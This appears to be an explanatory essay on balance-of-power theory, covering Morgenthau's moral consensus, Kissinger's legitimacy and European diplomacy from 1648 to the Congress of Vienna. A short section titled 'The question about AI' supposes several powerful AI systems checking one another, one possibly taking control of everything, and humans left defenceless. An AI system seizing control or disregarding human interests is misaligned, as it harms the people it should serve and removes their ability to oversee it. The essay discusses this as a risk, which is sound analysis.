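# Shared morality as a condition for restraint in a balance of power, from European states to AI systems

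## What is a balance of power, and what is restraint?

In a balance of power, several independent powers check one another so that none can dominate the rest. The term comes from the study of relations between states. Writers have found such balances among the Greek cities of the fifth century BC and the Italian cities of the fifteenth century, but the usual example is Europe from the mid-seventeenth century to the First World War. No government stood over the European powers to keep order, so any limits they observed came from one another's strength, their own interests, or ideas they held in common.

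Scholars disagree about how much the common ideas mattered, and two twentieth-century writers gave them great weight. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which soon became a textbook in American universities, Hans Morgenthau argued that a balance keeps its members moderate only when they already share a moral consensus, meaning common standards that limit the ends and means of competing powers. Henry Kissinger, later US Secretary of State, examined in *A World Restored* (1957) how European ministers rebuilt an order after Napoleon. He attributed that order's stability to its legitimacy, by which he meant that all the major powers accepted its framework, whether or not it was just.

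### How the checking works

Definitions differ on how equal the powers have to be. Infoplease's *balance of power* describes an approximate equilibrium among many rivals. *Balance of Power*, an early Encyclopaedia Britannica article, says a balance exists wherever some state or group of states can counteract the designs of the strongest, even if their forces are unequal. The article quotes Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, for whom the aim was to prevent any single state from being able to dominate and "prescribe laws to the others". The looser definition is more useful because real powers have seldom been equal.

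Suppose the power of three neighbouring states is measured by the number of army divisions each can field. A has 40, and B and C have 30 each. A could beat either neighbour alone, but not both together, because they have 60 between them.

Now A grows to 50 divisions and demands a province from B. C has lost nothing and might prefer to stay out. But if A conquers B and absorbs half of B's strength, A will have 65 divisions against C's 30, and C will have no allies left. So C joins B, and A, with 50 divisions against 60, withdraws its demand. None of the three has to be kind or fair for this to happen, because C protects B's province in order to save itself.

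The result depends on C choosing well and in time. C might hold back, hoping B will wear A down alone, or it might join A for a share of the spoils. C must also be ready to leave B and join A if B is the one that grows next year. Infoplease treats this willingness to switch alliances as crucial to the system, but a government bound to its ally by religion or dynasty may find it hard to switch. And if A had reached 65 divisions before anyone reacted, B and C would have combined too late.

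Real statesmen also have to guess at one another's strength, and they cannot be sure which power will become the aggressor. This is partly why Kissinger thought an exact balance was impossible.

### How far the powers may go

This mechanism does not determine how far the powers will go once they act. Suppose A refuses to withdraw, fights, and loses. B and C can then impose more or less what they like. They might move a border and send A home with 40 divisions, which restores the starting position. Or they might abolish A and each take half of its strength. They would then have 55 divisions each, and neither could dominate the other. Both settlements produce a balance of power, even though the second eliminates A.

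A weak neighbour is less safe. Suppose A, B and C again have 40, 30 and 30 divisions, and a fourth state, D, has 6. That is too few to save B or C from A, or to save A from B and C together. The three could quarrel over D, or they could agree to take a third of it each, which would give them 42, 32 and 32. B and C together would still outweigh A, by 64 to 42. The balance would be as sound as before, and the agreement might even have prevented a war, because all three gained equally. Austria, Prussia and Russia did much the same to Poland, which they divided among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795.

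Rivalry can also protect D. If the three cannot agree on how to divide D, each has a reason to stop the others from taking it alone. The historian A.J.P. Taylor credited the mutual jealousy of the great powers with preserving Europe's small states in the later nineteenth century, when those states could not have preserved themselves. D may therefore survive or disappear under a balance of power, depending largely on whether the stronger states can strike a bargain at its expense.

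### Members, outsiders and the kinds of restraint

A, B and C are members of the balance, and D is an outsider. A member is a power strong enough to take part and recognised by the other members as one of them. An outsider is a non-member that the balance affects. Strength alone does not make a power a member. The Ottoman Empire had fought European powers for centuries before they formally admitted it to their circle in 1856. Defeat does not always end membership. France lost the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and was back among the consulting powers by 1818. Outsiders include small neighbouring states, peoples overseas, and populations inside the members' own borders who want a state of their own.

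Restraint means limits on a power's aims, its methods, or both. State A may aim to take one province from state B, or to eliminate B entirely. Its methods may be limited to fighting B's army, or may include burning B's towns. A state can limit one without limiting the other. It may shell a city to rubble over a small border claim, or annex all of a neighbour's territory by threat or treaty without any fighting.

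British leaders disagreed over their aims in the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought Russia. Lord Palmerston, who led Britain for the later part of the war, wanted to greatly reduce Russia's territory and power. As the historian Paul Schroeder (1986) recounts in *The 19th-Century International System*, Palmerston could not persuade even his own cabinet to go that far, and the peace left the map of Europe almost unchanged. The fighting still caused heavy losses, and the cabinet's restraint applied to Britain's aims in the war rather than to how soldiers fought it.

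Restraint toward members limits what the powers try to do to one another, and restraint toward outsiders what they do to everybody else. A good record on one is no evidence of a good record on the other. The two are easy to confuse because histories of diplomacy tend to judge success from the members' point of view. Schroeder, for example, counts the suppression of revolutions in Naples, Piedmont, Spain and the Danubian Principalities "by international action, without serious European quarrels" among the achievements of European diplomacy after 1815. The great powers cooperated closely in suppressing these revolutions, which in Naples included using an Austrian army against the revolutionaries.

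The evidence is also hard to interpret because a power may hold back out of fear or because it accepts a standard that forbids the act, and the two can look alike from outside. If A stands down with 50 divisions against 60, fear is enough to explain the decision without a shared morality. If A stands down with 50 against 30, and C is certain to stay out, fear of defeat explains much less. A may still have other selfish reasons, such as the cost of the war or the trade it would lose, but in cases like this Morgenthau's and Kissinger's claims about shared morality could help explain its restraint.

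D is almost always in this position. It cannot frighten anyone. If the members spare it, they do so because they fear one another, find D more useful intact, or hold some standard that covers D and not just fellow members.

### Europe from 1648 to 1914

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from Europe, and the order of events is as follows.

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Its negotiators mentioned a balance of power, but the idea does not appear in the treaties. The Treaty of Utrecht made it explicit in 1713, after a coalition had fought to contain Louis XIV's France.

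James Sofka argues that after Utrecht the major states each sought primacy, and that any unsteady balance that resulted may have been unintended. On this reading, the eighteenth century resembles the example of A, B and C, in which a rough equilibrium appears though nobody aims at it. Peace was hard to keep even for governments that wanted it. Schroeder points out that Britain and France tried and failed to avoid war with each other in 1739–41 and again in 1754–56. The Habsburg emperor Charles VI worked hard to secure a peaceful succession for his daughter Maria Theresa, but a European war followed her accession in 1740.

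From 1792 to 1815 France, first under revolutionary governments and then under Napoleon, fought a series of coalitions of the other powers. At his height Napoleon controlled or intimidated most of the continent, so for some years the balance of power had almost failed.

The Congress of Vienna met from November 1814 to June 1815 to settle the peace. More than 200 European states and lesser bodies sent representatives, but the five great powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia) dominated. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, these powers had no agreed detailed plan, but they shared a readiness for reconciliation and a deep hostility to revolution. Tsar Alexander I of Russia hoped to make Europe a "Christian nation", while Britain wanted a quiet continent so that it could consolidate its expansion elsewhere, yet both could sign the same settlement. Historians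 still argue about whether that amounts to a shared morality or to different interests that happened to coincide.

After 1815 the great powers began consulting one another on disputes that might lead to war, a practice that became known as the Concert of Europe. Some historians think it broke down in the 1820s, when the powers quarreled over how to treat liberal revolts, while others think it lasted until 1914.

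By Schroeder's count, the Crimean War was the first war between European great powers in 39 years. The wars of Italian and German unification then changed Europe's borders between 1859 and 1871. Austria fought France in 1859 and Prussia in 1866, and Prussia fought France in 1870. None of these wars involved all the great powers. For more than four decades afterward, the great powers kept the peace with one another in Europe while dividing most of Africa among themselves. By 1914 they had formed two rigid camps, the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente, and the war that began that summer ended the system.

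The length of the "century of peace" after the Vienna settlement depends on which wars count. Kissinger writes that the settlement lasted almost exactly a century, which is fair if only a general war among the great powers counts. If any war between two of them counts, the peace lasted 39 years, and if wars involving people outside the great powers count too, there was no such peace.

### The question about AI

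The same problem arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose there were several powerful AI systems, each able to act independently and none able to dominate the rest. They might check one another much as the European powers did, and that could stop any one of them from taking control of everything. But if people were by then too weak to defend themselves against any of the systems, they would be in D's position in the example, and each system's caution about its rivals would not by itself protect them. A shared morality might restrain the systems further. Developers train today's leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and the systems might take from it some common standard of conduct, as European statesmen took one from a common culture. This would help only if the systems actually held such a standard, if it governed what they do as well as what they write, and if it covered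 humans as well as other AI systems.

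## Why did Morgenthau think a balance needs a moral consensus?

Morgenthau is better known for his views on power than on morality. He taught a generation of American students that the struggle for power is inseparable from social life and that no treaty or international body would abolish it. He had personal reasons for pessimism. As Lebow recounts in *The Tragic Vision of Politics*, Morgenthau grew up Jewish in Coburg, which in 1929 became the first German town to elect a Nazi-majority council. He left Germany for Geneva and Madrid before settling in the United States, and he lost family in the Holocaust. He thought the Western democracies had helped cause the Second World War by trusting the League of Nations and paper agreements while neglecting their armies.

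Given these views, it is surprising that Morgenthau made the balance of power depend on shared morals. He reached this position by examining the balance as a device for keeping order. In *Politics Among Nations*, he called it uncertain, unreal and inadequate, and each of these faults leads to the next.

### The faults of an unaided balance

The balance is uncertain because nobody can measure power well. Diplomats of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries counted territory, population and armaments, which at least gave them something to bargain over. But a state's strength also depends on the morale of its people and the quality of its government, which ministers can only guess at. Alliances make strength even harder to estimate because allies may not fight. Germany and Austria-Hungary had a treaty with Italy in the summer of 1914, but Italy stayed neutral and joined the other side the following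 year.

If power is uncertain, no sensible government will aim for equality. Suppose two alliances have 60 divisions each, and each can estimate the other's strength only to within 10. To be sure of not falling behind, one side needs 70. The other now faces a rival that appears to have about 70 but might have 80, so it needs 80, and there is no number at which both can feel safe. Morgenthau called the balance unreal because governments profess to want an equilibrium but have to seek as large a margin of superiority as they can get. A state that is temporarily ahead also has a reason to strike before it loses its lead, so Morgenthau regarded preventive war as a natural product of the balance. He thought most official talk of preserving the balance was a cover for seeking or keeping an advantage.

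Morgenthau believed that for most of three centuries the balance of power had kept any one state from ruling Europe and had preserved the independence of most of the others. But if the balance drives every state to pile up power, it seems that Europe should have ended in an empire or in ruins. He concluded that the balance alone could not have prevented this, and that something else must have been restraining the states.

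Morgenthau inferred a moral consensus because rivalry alone explained too little of the restraint between states. Most of his argument depends on this inference. At least at this stage of the book, he did not support it with direct evidence, such as a cabinet rejecting a profitable war on grounds of conscience.

### The republic of Europe

Morgenthau found this consensus in the writers of the period. He relies most on the historian Edward Gibbon, who in 1781, while Britain was losing a war to its American colonies and their European allies, proposed to regard Europe as "one great republic". Gibbon thought the balance of power would keep shifting, and that Britain might rise or sink with it, without serious damage to the arts, laws and manners that Europeans shared. He believed that the "mutual influence of fear and shame" restrained the abuses of tyrants, and that wars had become moderate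 and indecisive.

Morgenthau then cites three other writers. François Fénelon, the French archbishop who tutored Louis XIV's grandson, described Christendom as a kind of general republic whose members owed it to one another and to themselves to stop any member from overturning the balance. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the peoples of Europe already formed an unacknowledged nation, with a political system just solid enough to survive constant agitation. Vattel wrote that Europe had once been a confused heap of separate pieces but had become a connected body by his time.

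Lebow reports that the sociologist Barrington Moore, reviewing the book in 1949, complained that where Morgenthau should have proved a point he tended to quote someone instead, ideally a writer who had died a century or more earlier. The complaint is fair here. Gibbon and the other three never had to decide whether to start a war. Their testimony is good evidence that educated Europeans thought of themselves as belonging to one society, but weaker evidence that this belief changed what kings did with their armies.

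Beyond the quotations, Morgenthau also explains why a balance should need a moral consensus. He borrows John Stuart Mill's remark that in politics, as in mechanics, the power that drives an engine has to come from outside the machinery. He argues that before opposing forces can restrain states, the states have to restrain themselves by accepting the balance as the framework of their rivalry. Each may try to shift the balance, but all must tacitly agree that the balance itself will outlast the contest.

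In the example of A, B and C, this agreement would stop B and C from abolishing A after beating it, even though they could do so and still leave a balance.

Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, finds two separate processes in Morgenthau's account. In one, states meet power with power, which Morgenthau thought "crude and unreliable". In the other, shared rules and norms limit the rivalry. Little points out that Morgenthau modeled the second process on constitutional government, in which one branch checks another inside a framework that all of them accept. Among states, the nearest thing to a constitution is a peace treaty after a major war, when the powers negotiate how much each should have. Morgenthau's example is the peace of 1783, when the large coalition that had defeated Britain let it keep Canada and did not try to crush it.

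Morgenthau argued that in the eighteenth century the moral consensus strengthened the tendency toward moderation, and each moderate settlement made overthrowing the system look more hopeless. In favourable conditions, restraint should therefore become easier with time.

Lebow puts the consensus at the centre of Morgenthau's realism. Morgenthau listed several things that had helped the old balance to work: the large number of powers, which allowed many combinations; Britain's readiness to support the weaker side; and a colonial frontier where the powers could find compensation. But on Lebow's reading, he thought the sense of community mattered more than any of these, and more than the distribution of military strength. Many later realists dropped this part of the theory. Lebow blames Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, and his followers for removing the tensions and nuance from Morgenthau's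 theory to make it more scientific.

Critics complained that Morgenthau used "balance of power" in several senses without distinguishing them, including any distribution of power and a preponderance held by states that want to keep things as they are. He also called the balance inevitable in one place and only a general tendency in another. Lebow thinks some of the contradictions disappear if one separates the principle of balancing, which Morgenthau applied to all politics, from its practice, which often failed because leaders misjudged a threat or lacked the will to meet it. Moral consensus affects the practice. States will always have a reason to combine against the strongest, but how well they do it and how far they go when they win depend on conditions that change over time.

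### A sport for princes

Morgenthau wrote that the moral consensus prevailed from 1648 to 1772 and again from 1815 to 1933. The first period begins with the Peace of Westphalia and ends with the first partition of Poland. The second runs from the Vienna settlement to Hitler taking power.

In his account of the first period, Morgenthau attributed the exceptional savagery of the Thirty Years' War to religious parties that each wanted to impose their creed on everyone else. After a century of such wars, the survivors had learned to tolerate one another. Princes then pursued advantage more coolly, each assuming that the others were as selfish as himself, and skill and luck decided who gained. Foreign policy became a sport in which all the players recognised the same rules and played for the same limited stakes.

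In Morgenthau's account, which Little summarizes, Europe's rulers and diplomats also knew one another. The royal houses were related by marriage. Their diplomats were aristocrats who spoke French among themselves and shared a way of life, so an Austrian ambassador felt more at home at Versailles than among Austrian commoners. A diplomat might serve several monarchs during his career, and he could properly accept money from a foreign court for helping to conclude a treaty. Morgenthau tells of the Prussian minister Karl August von Hardenberg, who received valuables worth 30,000 francs from the French government after the two countries made peace in 1795 and complained that the gift was too small. Morgenthau thought such payments, which a modern reader would consider bribes, gave diplomats a strong incentive to settle disputes quickly and keep their governments' aims within narrow limits.

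In the second period, he says, the consensus rested on different principles. After 1815, fear of revolution and of a French revival united the monarchs around Christian, royal and European principles, and the idea of the nation state was added to these later in the century.

Both periods raise difficulties. Eighteenth-century princes changed sides whenever it suited them, a practice Morgenthau called "impervious to moral considerations". He defended it as amoral rather than immoral, an elegant manoeuvre within rules that everyone accepted. But as Little observes, he does not explain in any detail what those rules were. He has also just described governments that must seek all the power they can get, and it is hard to see how the same governments could treat foreign policy as a game for small stakes unless the moral consensus strongly restrained them.

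Sofka denies that a moral consensus restrained the eighteenth-century powers. By Little's account, he argues that the great powers frequently went to war to dismember their principal rival, and that lack of means stopped them. If he is right, the wars were indecisive because states could not raise enough money and men, and a moral consensus is not needed to explain the restraint. Even Morgenthau's best example is open to this reading. In 1783 the victors asked for less than they might have, but the coalition against Britain was itself close to exhaustion by then.

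The end date of 1933 is stranger still, because it places the First World War inside a period of consensus. Morgenthau could answer that the consensus concerned the survival of the state system, and that the victors of 1918 left a German state standing and tried to add a League of Nations to the old order. But Austria-Hungary, one of the original five great powers, broke up in the last weeks of the war, and the peacemakers confirmed the breakup. A consensus that allowed four years of fighting on that scale may have protected the state system, but it gave very little protection to the people living in it.

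### How a common standard holds a government back

Later in the book, Morgenthau turns from the historical record to how moral rules work. He warns against thinking either that morality governs foreign policy or that it has no effect on it. He observes that statesmen often do less to their rivals than they could, sometimes out of prudence and sometimes because a moral rule keeps them from considering a policy at all.

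Morgenthau uses Germany as an example. After 1870 Germany had more people and more industry than France, and its neighbours tried to contain it through alliances and war. Destroying Germany's population, as Rome had destroyed Carthage's, would have ended the problem permanently, and purely as a means to French security it would have had much to recommend it. But the governments of the time did not treat this as an option, so they never weighed its benefits against its drawbacks. For Morgenthau, when a state rules out mass killing in peacetime even though its interests might favour it, this shows that morality is restraining the state.

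Forged money is a smaller example. When someone proposed that Louis XV of France counterfeit Bank of England notes, he rejected the idea with horror. In 1792 the Austrian emperor Francis II refused a similar scheme against the French currency, even though it was meant to save Louis XVI. Both monarchs treated a useful weapon as beneath them. But a royalist expedition that sailed from England to Brittany in 1795 carried forged French notes.

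This partly solves the problem of telling fear from principle. A power that considers an act and decides against it may have found it too dangerous, and may change its mind when the danger passes, whereas a power that never considers the act will keep abstaining even when it is safe. Records of deliberation seldom show what nobody thought of, so the clearest cases are those, like the forged notes, in which somebody proposed the act and met with disgust.

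A rule of this kind is more useful when a government can count on its rivals to follow it too. Morgenthau's princes each expected the others to share their standards, and he says they were justified. This matters for the arms race described above, because uncertainty about a rival's strength is most frightening when defeat could mean extinction. A moral consensus does not make power easier to measure, but it makes mistakes less dangerous. If A is confident that B and C would take a province at most, it risks losing only a province by misjudging their numbers, so it can accept a smaller margin of safety.

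Morgenthau distinguishes ethics, mores and law by the penalty for breaking a rule. The same rule, such as the one against killing, can belong to all three. If A kills B and feels remorse, the penalty is one of ethics. If the neighbours shun A and refuse to do business with him, it is one of mores, the unwritten customs of a society. If the police arrest A and a court tries and punishes him, it is one of law.

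A society protects what it values most by using all of these penalties together. A would-be murderer faces his own conscience, ostracism and prison. For lesser matters one penalty may be enough. Conscience is usually the only check on ordinary lying, only social disapproval enforces the rules of fashion, and the law is the main check on traffic offences. When rules conflict, people tend to follow the one with the stronger penalty. Morgenthau mentions European countries whose criminal codes forbade duelling while their military codes required it of officers.

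Each of these penalties is weaker among states. International law has no police force behind it, so the injured state must usually enforce its own rights. Morgenthau could also find no case in modern history in which a spontaneous reaction of world opinion had deterred a government from a foreign policy. He pointed to Japan's attack on China and Italy's attack on Ethiopia in the 1930s, which went ahead despite wide condemnation.

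That left rulers' consciences and the opinion of the small circle of people whose respect they wanted. In the age of princes this was a real sanction, because the circle was close and the code applied to each ruler personally. A king who broke his word risked his own honour and reputation, and if he was a believer he expected to answer to God for it.

### Why the consensus decayed

If restraint came mostly from conscience and reputation, anything that weakened them would also weaken restraint. Morgenthau attributed the decline to two changes in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that he thought had weakened them.

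One change was that elected politicians and salaried officials, who answered to parties, parliaments and voters at home, replaced the aristocrats who had governed. A foreign minister no longer belonged to the same society as his counterparts abroad. He might lose office next month, and his successor might have quite different views about what was permissible. Morgenthau argued that moral rules operate in the minds of individuals, so an effective international ethics needs identifiable people who hold themselves responsible. When a large and shifting group makes the decisions, no single person's conscience can restrain them. He quoted the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who had suggested in 1923 that a moral order among states was nearer in the mid-eighteenth century than it was at the time he wrote.

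The older world disappeared slowly. When Otto von Bismarck left his post as Prussian ambassador in St Petersburg in the early 1860s, the tsar mistook his polite expression of regret for a wish to stay and offered him a place in the Russian service. Bismarck declined and thought the offer unremarkable, whereas an ambassador a century later would have had to report it to his security officers.

The other change was nationalism. The princes' code had stood above all of them. Once ordinary people gave their highest loyalty to the nation, its values became the standard, and soon people were treating those values as valid for everyone. Morgenthau distinguished this from nineteenth-century nationalism, whose supporters wanted a state for their own nation and could accept the same for their neighbours. Supporters of the newer kind claimed that their nation had the right to impose its standards on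 the rest. He saw the newer kind on more than one side. Woodrow Wilson, the US president, took his country into war in 1917 to make the world safe for democracy, and in the same year the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in the name of a revolution for all humanity.

According to Lebow, Morgenthau believed that people transfer to the state the aggressive impulses that law and ethics hold in check in their own lives. They admire the nation's egotism as patriotism, though they would find it shameful in a private person. The state therefore takes on ambitions that domestic morality has suppressed, and almost nothing above it restrains them. Morgenthau traced this absence to the Enlightenment, whose faith in reason had undermined religion and the restraints that went with it.

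This is in some tension with his admiration for the eighteenth century, since the tolerant scepticism he credits with cooling the wars of religion also came from the Enlightenment. Perhaps the same ideas calmed a small class of rulers and later dissolved the beliefs that restrained everyone else, though Morgenthau does not put it that way.

In diplomacy, compromise came to look like betrayal. Two princes quarrelling over a province could split it, but two nations that each think they carry the moral law for mankind have nothing to split, and each sees the other as an enemy of humanity instead of a rival who wants the same things. In the book's best-known passage, Morgenthau describes nationalistic masses meeting "under an empty sky from which the gods have departed". Each believes it serves Providence or history, and none notices that they no longer share a higher morality that binds them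 all.

On this account, strong moral conviction can make a power more dangerous. The princes were often cynical, but they restrained themselves because they shared a standard and applied it to their own conduct. The religious armies of the Thirty Years' War were full of sincere believers whose strong convictions weakened restraint because each side held its own.

Morgenthau thought that little of the old arrangement remained by the time he wrote. There were two great powers instead of many, Britain could no longer tip the balance, and one of the two powers rejected the premises of the existing order. He described the result as a "primitive spectacle of two giants eyeing each other with watchful suspicion". Only the mechanical part of the balance still operated, without the moral consensus, and he expected it to show all the faults he had found in the balance of power.

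### Shared words and shared judgments

In a chapter on world public opinion, Morgenthau rejected the idea that a new consensus was forming. An optimist in 1948 could have argued that it was, because people everywhere said they wanted peace, justice and freedom, and radio and air travel were drawing them together.

Morgenthau granted that all people want to live and that none want to be at another's mercy. But they live in different conditions, so they build different convictions on these shared desires. People in two countries can therefore both approve of "democracy" or "justice" but mean different things by it. Faster communication does not solve this, because it spreads the words further but people still interpret them through their own experience.

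Morgenthau's main example is the Fourteen Points, the peace programme that Wilson announced in January 1918. It called for open diplomacy, free navigation of the seas, the removal of trade barriers, borders that followed nationality in several disputed regions, and an association of nations. People on both sides of the war welcomed it, and Germany asked for an armistice on that basis. If mankind ever reached a consensus on how states should treat one another, it seems to have done so in the last months of that war.

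Morgenthau based his analysis on the work of the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had helped prepare the Points and wrote about their reception in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann thought people were sincerely enthusiastic about the Points but only appeared to agree on them. Everyone found something in the document to like, and nobody risked discussing the details. Its phrases stood for opposing ideas but aroused the same emotion, and until the settlement was made, each group could read its own hopes into them. He compared the process to going up in a balloon, where one throws the concrete objects overboard to rise high enough to include everyone, and then can see a long way but make out very little.

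The descent began before the armistice. Britain would not commit itself on the freedom of the seas. The Allied governments took "restoration" of invaded territory to include compensation for all damage to their civilians, which the Germans had not expected. Wilson had promised Italy a frontier along recognisable lines of nationality, but the Italians wanted the Alpine watershed for its military value and got it, along with more than 200,000 German speakers. Many Austrians thought self-determination would let them join Germany, but the peace treaties forbade this unless the League agreed. Each government could defend its position in the language of the Points, and many people in the defeated countries concluded that the victors had cheated them.

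Morgenthau thought attitudes to war followed the same pattern. Practically everyone condemned war in the abstract, but people judged a particular war by what it meant for their own country. Their shared abhorrence of war could not restrain a government that was about to start one, because its own citizens did not see that war as the kind they abhorred.

Morgenthau therefore requires rivals to agree about particular cases, which is stricter than requiring them to agree on general principles. Eighteenth-century princes did not need a declaration of principles because, on most questions, they could predict what the others would regard as going too far. The admirers of the Fourteen Points could not predict this about any disputed frontier, even though they had a declaration. To test whether rivals have a moral consensus, one must give each of them the same concrete case, preferably one in which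 their interests differ, and see whether they set the same limits.

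## What did Kissinger mean by legitimacy?

Kissinger agreed with Morgenthau that a balance of power needs something besides power to keep it moderate, but he thought the powers had to agree on less. He too was a refugee from Nazi Germany. According to Classics of Strategy's *Henry Kissinger, A World Restored*, he served in the US Army during the Battle of the Bulge and in the occupation of Germany before writing the book as a doctoral thesis at Harvard. He finished it in 1954. His peers thought the diplomacy of 1815 was an odd subject for the nuclear age, but Kissinger believed that governments still faced the old problem of how to keep an international order stable.

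In the introduction, Kissinger described legitimacy as an agreement among states about which arrangements can work and which aims and methods of foreign policy are acceptable. The arrangements did not have to be just, and a power could resent its place in the order as long as it was not so dissatisfied that it tried to overturn the whole arrangement, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles of 1919.

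### What a legitimate order allows

Powers in a legitimate order still quarrel and sometimes fight, but they fight in the name of the existing structure and justify the peace that follows as a better version of what everyone had already accepted. In the example of A, B and C, A may go to war with B over a province and still assume B will survive and attend the next conference.

For one power to feel perfectly safe, the others would have to be helpless, and they would then have good reason to overturn the settlement. Kissinger therefore thought that a settlement would be stable only if every power was somewhat dissatisfied with it.

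Kissinger also thought that powers that put peace above everything else leave themselves at the mercy of the most ruthless among them. If the others will give up anything to avoid a war, a ruthless power can get what it wants by threatening one. Stability becomes possible when there are some principles the powers won't give up even for peace.

Kissinger held that every settlement has a legitimizing principle, which the powers use to weigh competing claims. They use it to settle marginal cases, but no major power will sacrifice its basic security to it. A reviewer in The Spectator (1957) described it as the formula that an age happens to accept, such as primogeniture or election, and thought a statesman had little say in choosing it. In the eighteenth century nobody would have thought that a state needed a single language. By 1919 the victors took national self-determination for granted. Kissinger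 blamed this principle more than the war for the end of Austria-Hungary, although the national councils that broke up the empire had appealed to it before the peacemakers met.

A shared principle can also help a power that rejects the order. In 1938 Hitler claimed the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, in the name of self-determination. Britain and France had built the settlement of 1919 on that principle. Kissinger thought their commitment to it weakened their resistance until 1939, when Hitler annexed Bohemia and Moravia, where most people were Czech.

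### Why nothing reassures a revolutionary power

Kissinger called a state a revolutionary power if it rejected the framework itself and not merely its own place in it. Napoleon's France is the book's main example. Such a power may be greedy, but Kissinger allowed that it may also be sincerely afraid. All states feel threatened to some degree, because none can be sure of its neighbours, but nothing can reassure a revolutionary power.

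Suppose A fears an attack by B and C. If A accepts the order, B and C can offer it a concession, such as a border fortress or a promise to consult. A will still be in some danger, but it can tolerate that. If A finds any danger intolerable, B could hand over the fortress and halve its army, but A would still fear the remaining troops and any that B might raise later. A will feel safe only when B and C can no longer fight at all, which would leave them with no security of their own.

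Diplomacy fails in these conditions because negotiators need some common idea of a reasonable demand. Without one, each side takes the other's refusal as proof of bad faith. Each side uses conferences to win over powers that have not yet chosen a side, and the rivals go on to an arms race or a war.

Kissinger also explained why other powers are slow to recognize a revolutionary power. Governments used to a stable order assume that it is only bargaining hard, so they try to remove the grievance behind its demands with a limited concession. Anyone who objects seems alarmist, because the arguments that are sound in ordinary times all favour the concession. He attributed appeasement to this mistake, except where a government was playing for time.

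This definition of a revolutionary power is hard to apply in advance. Other states can see that their last offer failed to reassure a power, but not that every possible offer would fail. A frightened power that wants one more fortress may make the same demand as a revolutionary power that wants everything. If B and C wrongly decide that A is revolutionary, they will arm and stop negotiating, which may frighten A into wanting absolute security after all. Kissinger conceded that knowing how revolutionary situations develop is useless to a people that cannot recognise one, and he did not think they could rely on history to identify one for them.

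### Castlereagh's balance and Metternich's doctrine

For Kissinger, the balance of power limits what a state can gain by aggression, while legitimacy reduces its desire to attempt it. A state restrained only by superior force will attack when that force weakens. But an order that relies entirely on goodwill has no defence against a ruler who lacks it. Statesmen therefore need both a settlement that no major power badly wants to overturn and enough force to deter aggression that has some other cause.

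Kissinger associated each job with a minister. Britain was in danger only if a single power dominated the continent, so its foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, worked for a balance of forces. Austria was an empire of many peoples, and nationalism could break it up from within. Kissinger says that because a balance limits the scope of aggression without preventing it, the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, developed a doctrine of legitimacy to support the balance and made himself the doctrine's custodian. Metternich's doctrine favoured established monarchs and included a general right to intervene against revolution. Kissinger's own concept of legitimacy is broader and covers any framework that the major powers accept.

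In Kissinger's account, the balance came first. The powers came to accept it because it gave each of them some security, and in time they took it for granted. Morgenthau thought acceptance had to come first, because the balance can restrain states only after they have restrained themselves by accepting it. If Kissinger is right, rivals who share very little at the start could still develop a legitimate order, provided the arrangement served all of them well enough for long enough.

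### The quarrel over Poland and Saxony

The powers nearly went to war with one another while they were still negotiating the settlement. The historian Charles Webster reconstructs the crisis from the ministers' letters in *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, which he wrote in 1918 to inform British officials before the next great peace conference.

Napoleon had created the Duchy of Warsaw from Polish land that Prussia and Austria had taken in the partitions. Russian troops now held it, and Tsar Alexander wanted to make it a Polish kingdom with himself as king. Prussia stood to lose most of its Polish territory and wanted the kingdom of Saxony as compensation. Austria bordered both Poland and Saxony, and might find the Russians in Cracow and the Prussians in Dresden. According to an account in E-International Relations, Kissinger thought this danger from the east had become greater than the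 threat from France.

Castlereagh tried to unite Austria and Prussia against Russia. Austria would let Prussia have Saxony, and Prussia would join Austria and Britain in refusing to recognise Tsar Alexander's gains in Poland. Castlereagh also argued with Alexander in person. When Alexander pleaded a moral duty to the Poles, Castlereagh asked how he distinguished the Poles on one side of his new border from those on the other. Alexander then hinted that the question could end only one way, because he already held the territory. Castlereagh replied, with no visible effect, that Alexander would surely not want to rest his claim on conquest, against the general opinion of Europe. This was an appeal to legitimacy in Kissinger's sense, because Castlereagh admitted that Russia had the force and asked whether the other powers would accept the result.

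Metternich agreed to the plan in writing on 22 October 1814, with conditions. The three eastern monarchs then visited Budapest, where Alexander furiously denounced Metternich and Hardenberg, by now the Prussian chancellor, in front of their sovereigns. The king of Prussia gave way at once and the plan collapsed. Kissinger (1956), in *The Congress of Vienna*, suspected that Metternich had never expected to get his way on Poland and had used the negotiation to isolate Prussia over Saxony. He admitted he had no proof, but noted that Metternich never negotiated so badly or surrendered so easily at any other time.

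Prussia now relied on Russia's help to get Saxony, and Russia handed over the occupation of the country to Prussian troops. In December Metternich withdrew his offer. Hardenberg was so angry that he showed Alexander Metternich's confidential letters, and the tsar tried to have Metternich dismissed. The great powers began to prepare their armies. At the end of the month Hardenberg announced that Prussia would treat any refusal to recognise its rights in Saxony as a declaration of war. Castlereagh answered that if they were to negotiate under such threats, they had better break up the Congress.

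In November 1814, the British government told its foreign secretary, Castlereagh, not to involve Britain in a war over anything under discussion at Vienna. On 3 January 1815, he nevertheless signed a secret treaty he had drafted with Austria and France, under which the three countries would fight together if Prussia attacked. The allies had marched into Paris as France's enemies only nine months earlier.

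Within days Hardenberg privately told Castlereagh that he would yield. Alexander had heard rumours of the treaty and asked Castlereagh about it, and the Russian negotiators then worked hard for a compromise. The Austrian generals now wanted to press their advantage and deny Prussia the fortress of Torgau, but Castlereagh refused to risk the peace of Europe for "two or three hundred thousand subjects more or less". He persuaded Alexander to give Prussia the fortress town of Thorn, and in return Prussia gave up its claim to Leipzig. He also made Hanover and Holland reduce their claims so that Prussia could have more land in western Germany. By 6 February the powers had settled the main terms.

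Prussia received about two-fifths of Saxony, with 850,000 inhabitants, and large territories on the Rhine. Russia kept most of the Duchy of Warsaw as a kingdom with its own constitution, and Prussia and Austria kept other parts of Poland. The powers had agreed that they did not need the king of Saxony's consent, and none of them seriously considered making Poland independent.

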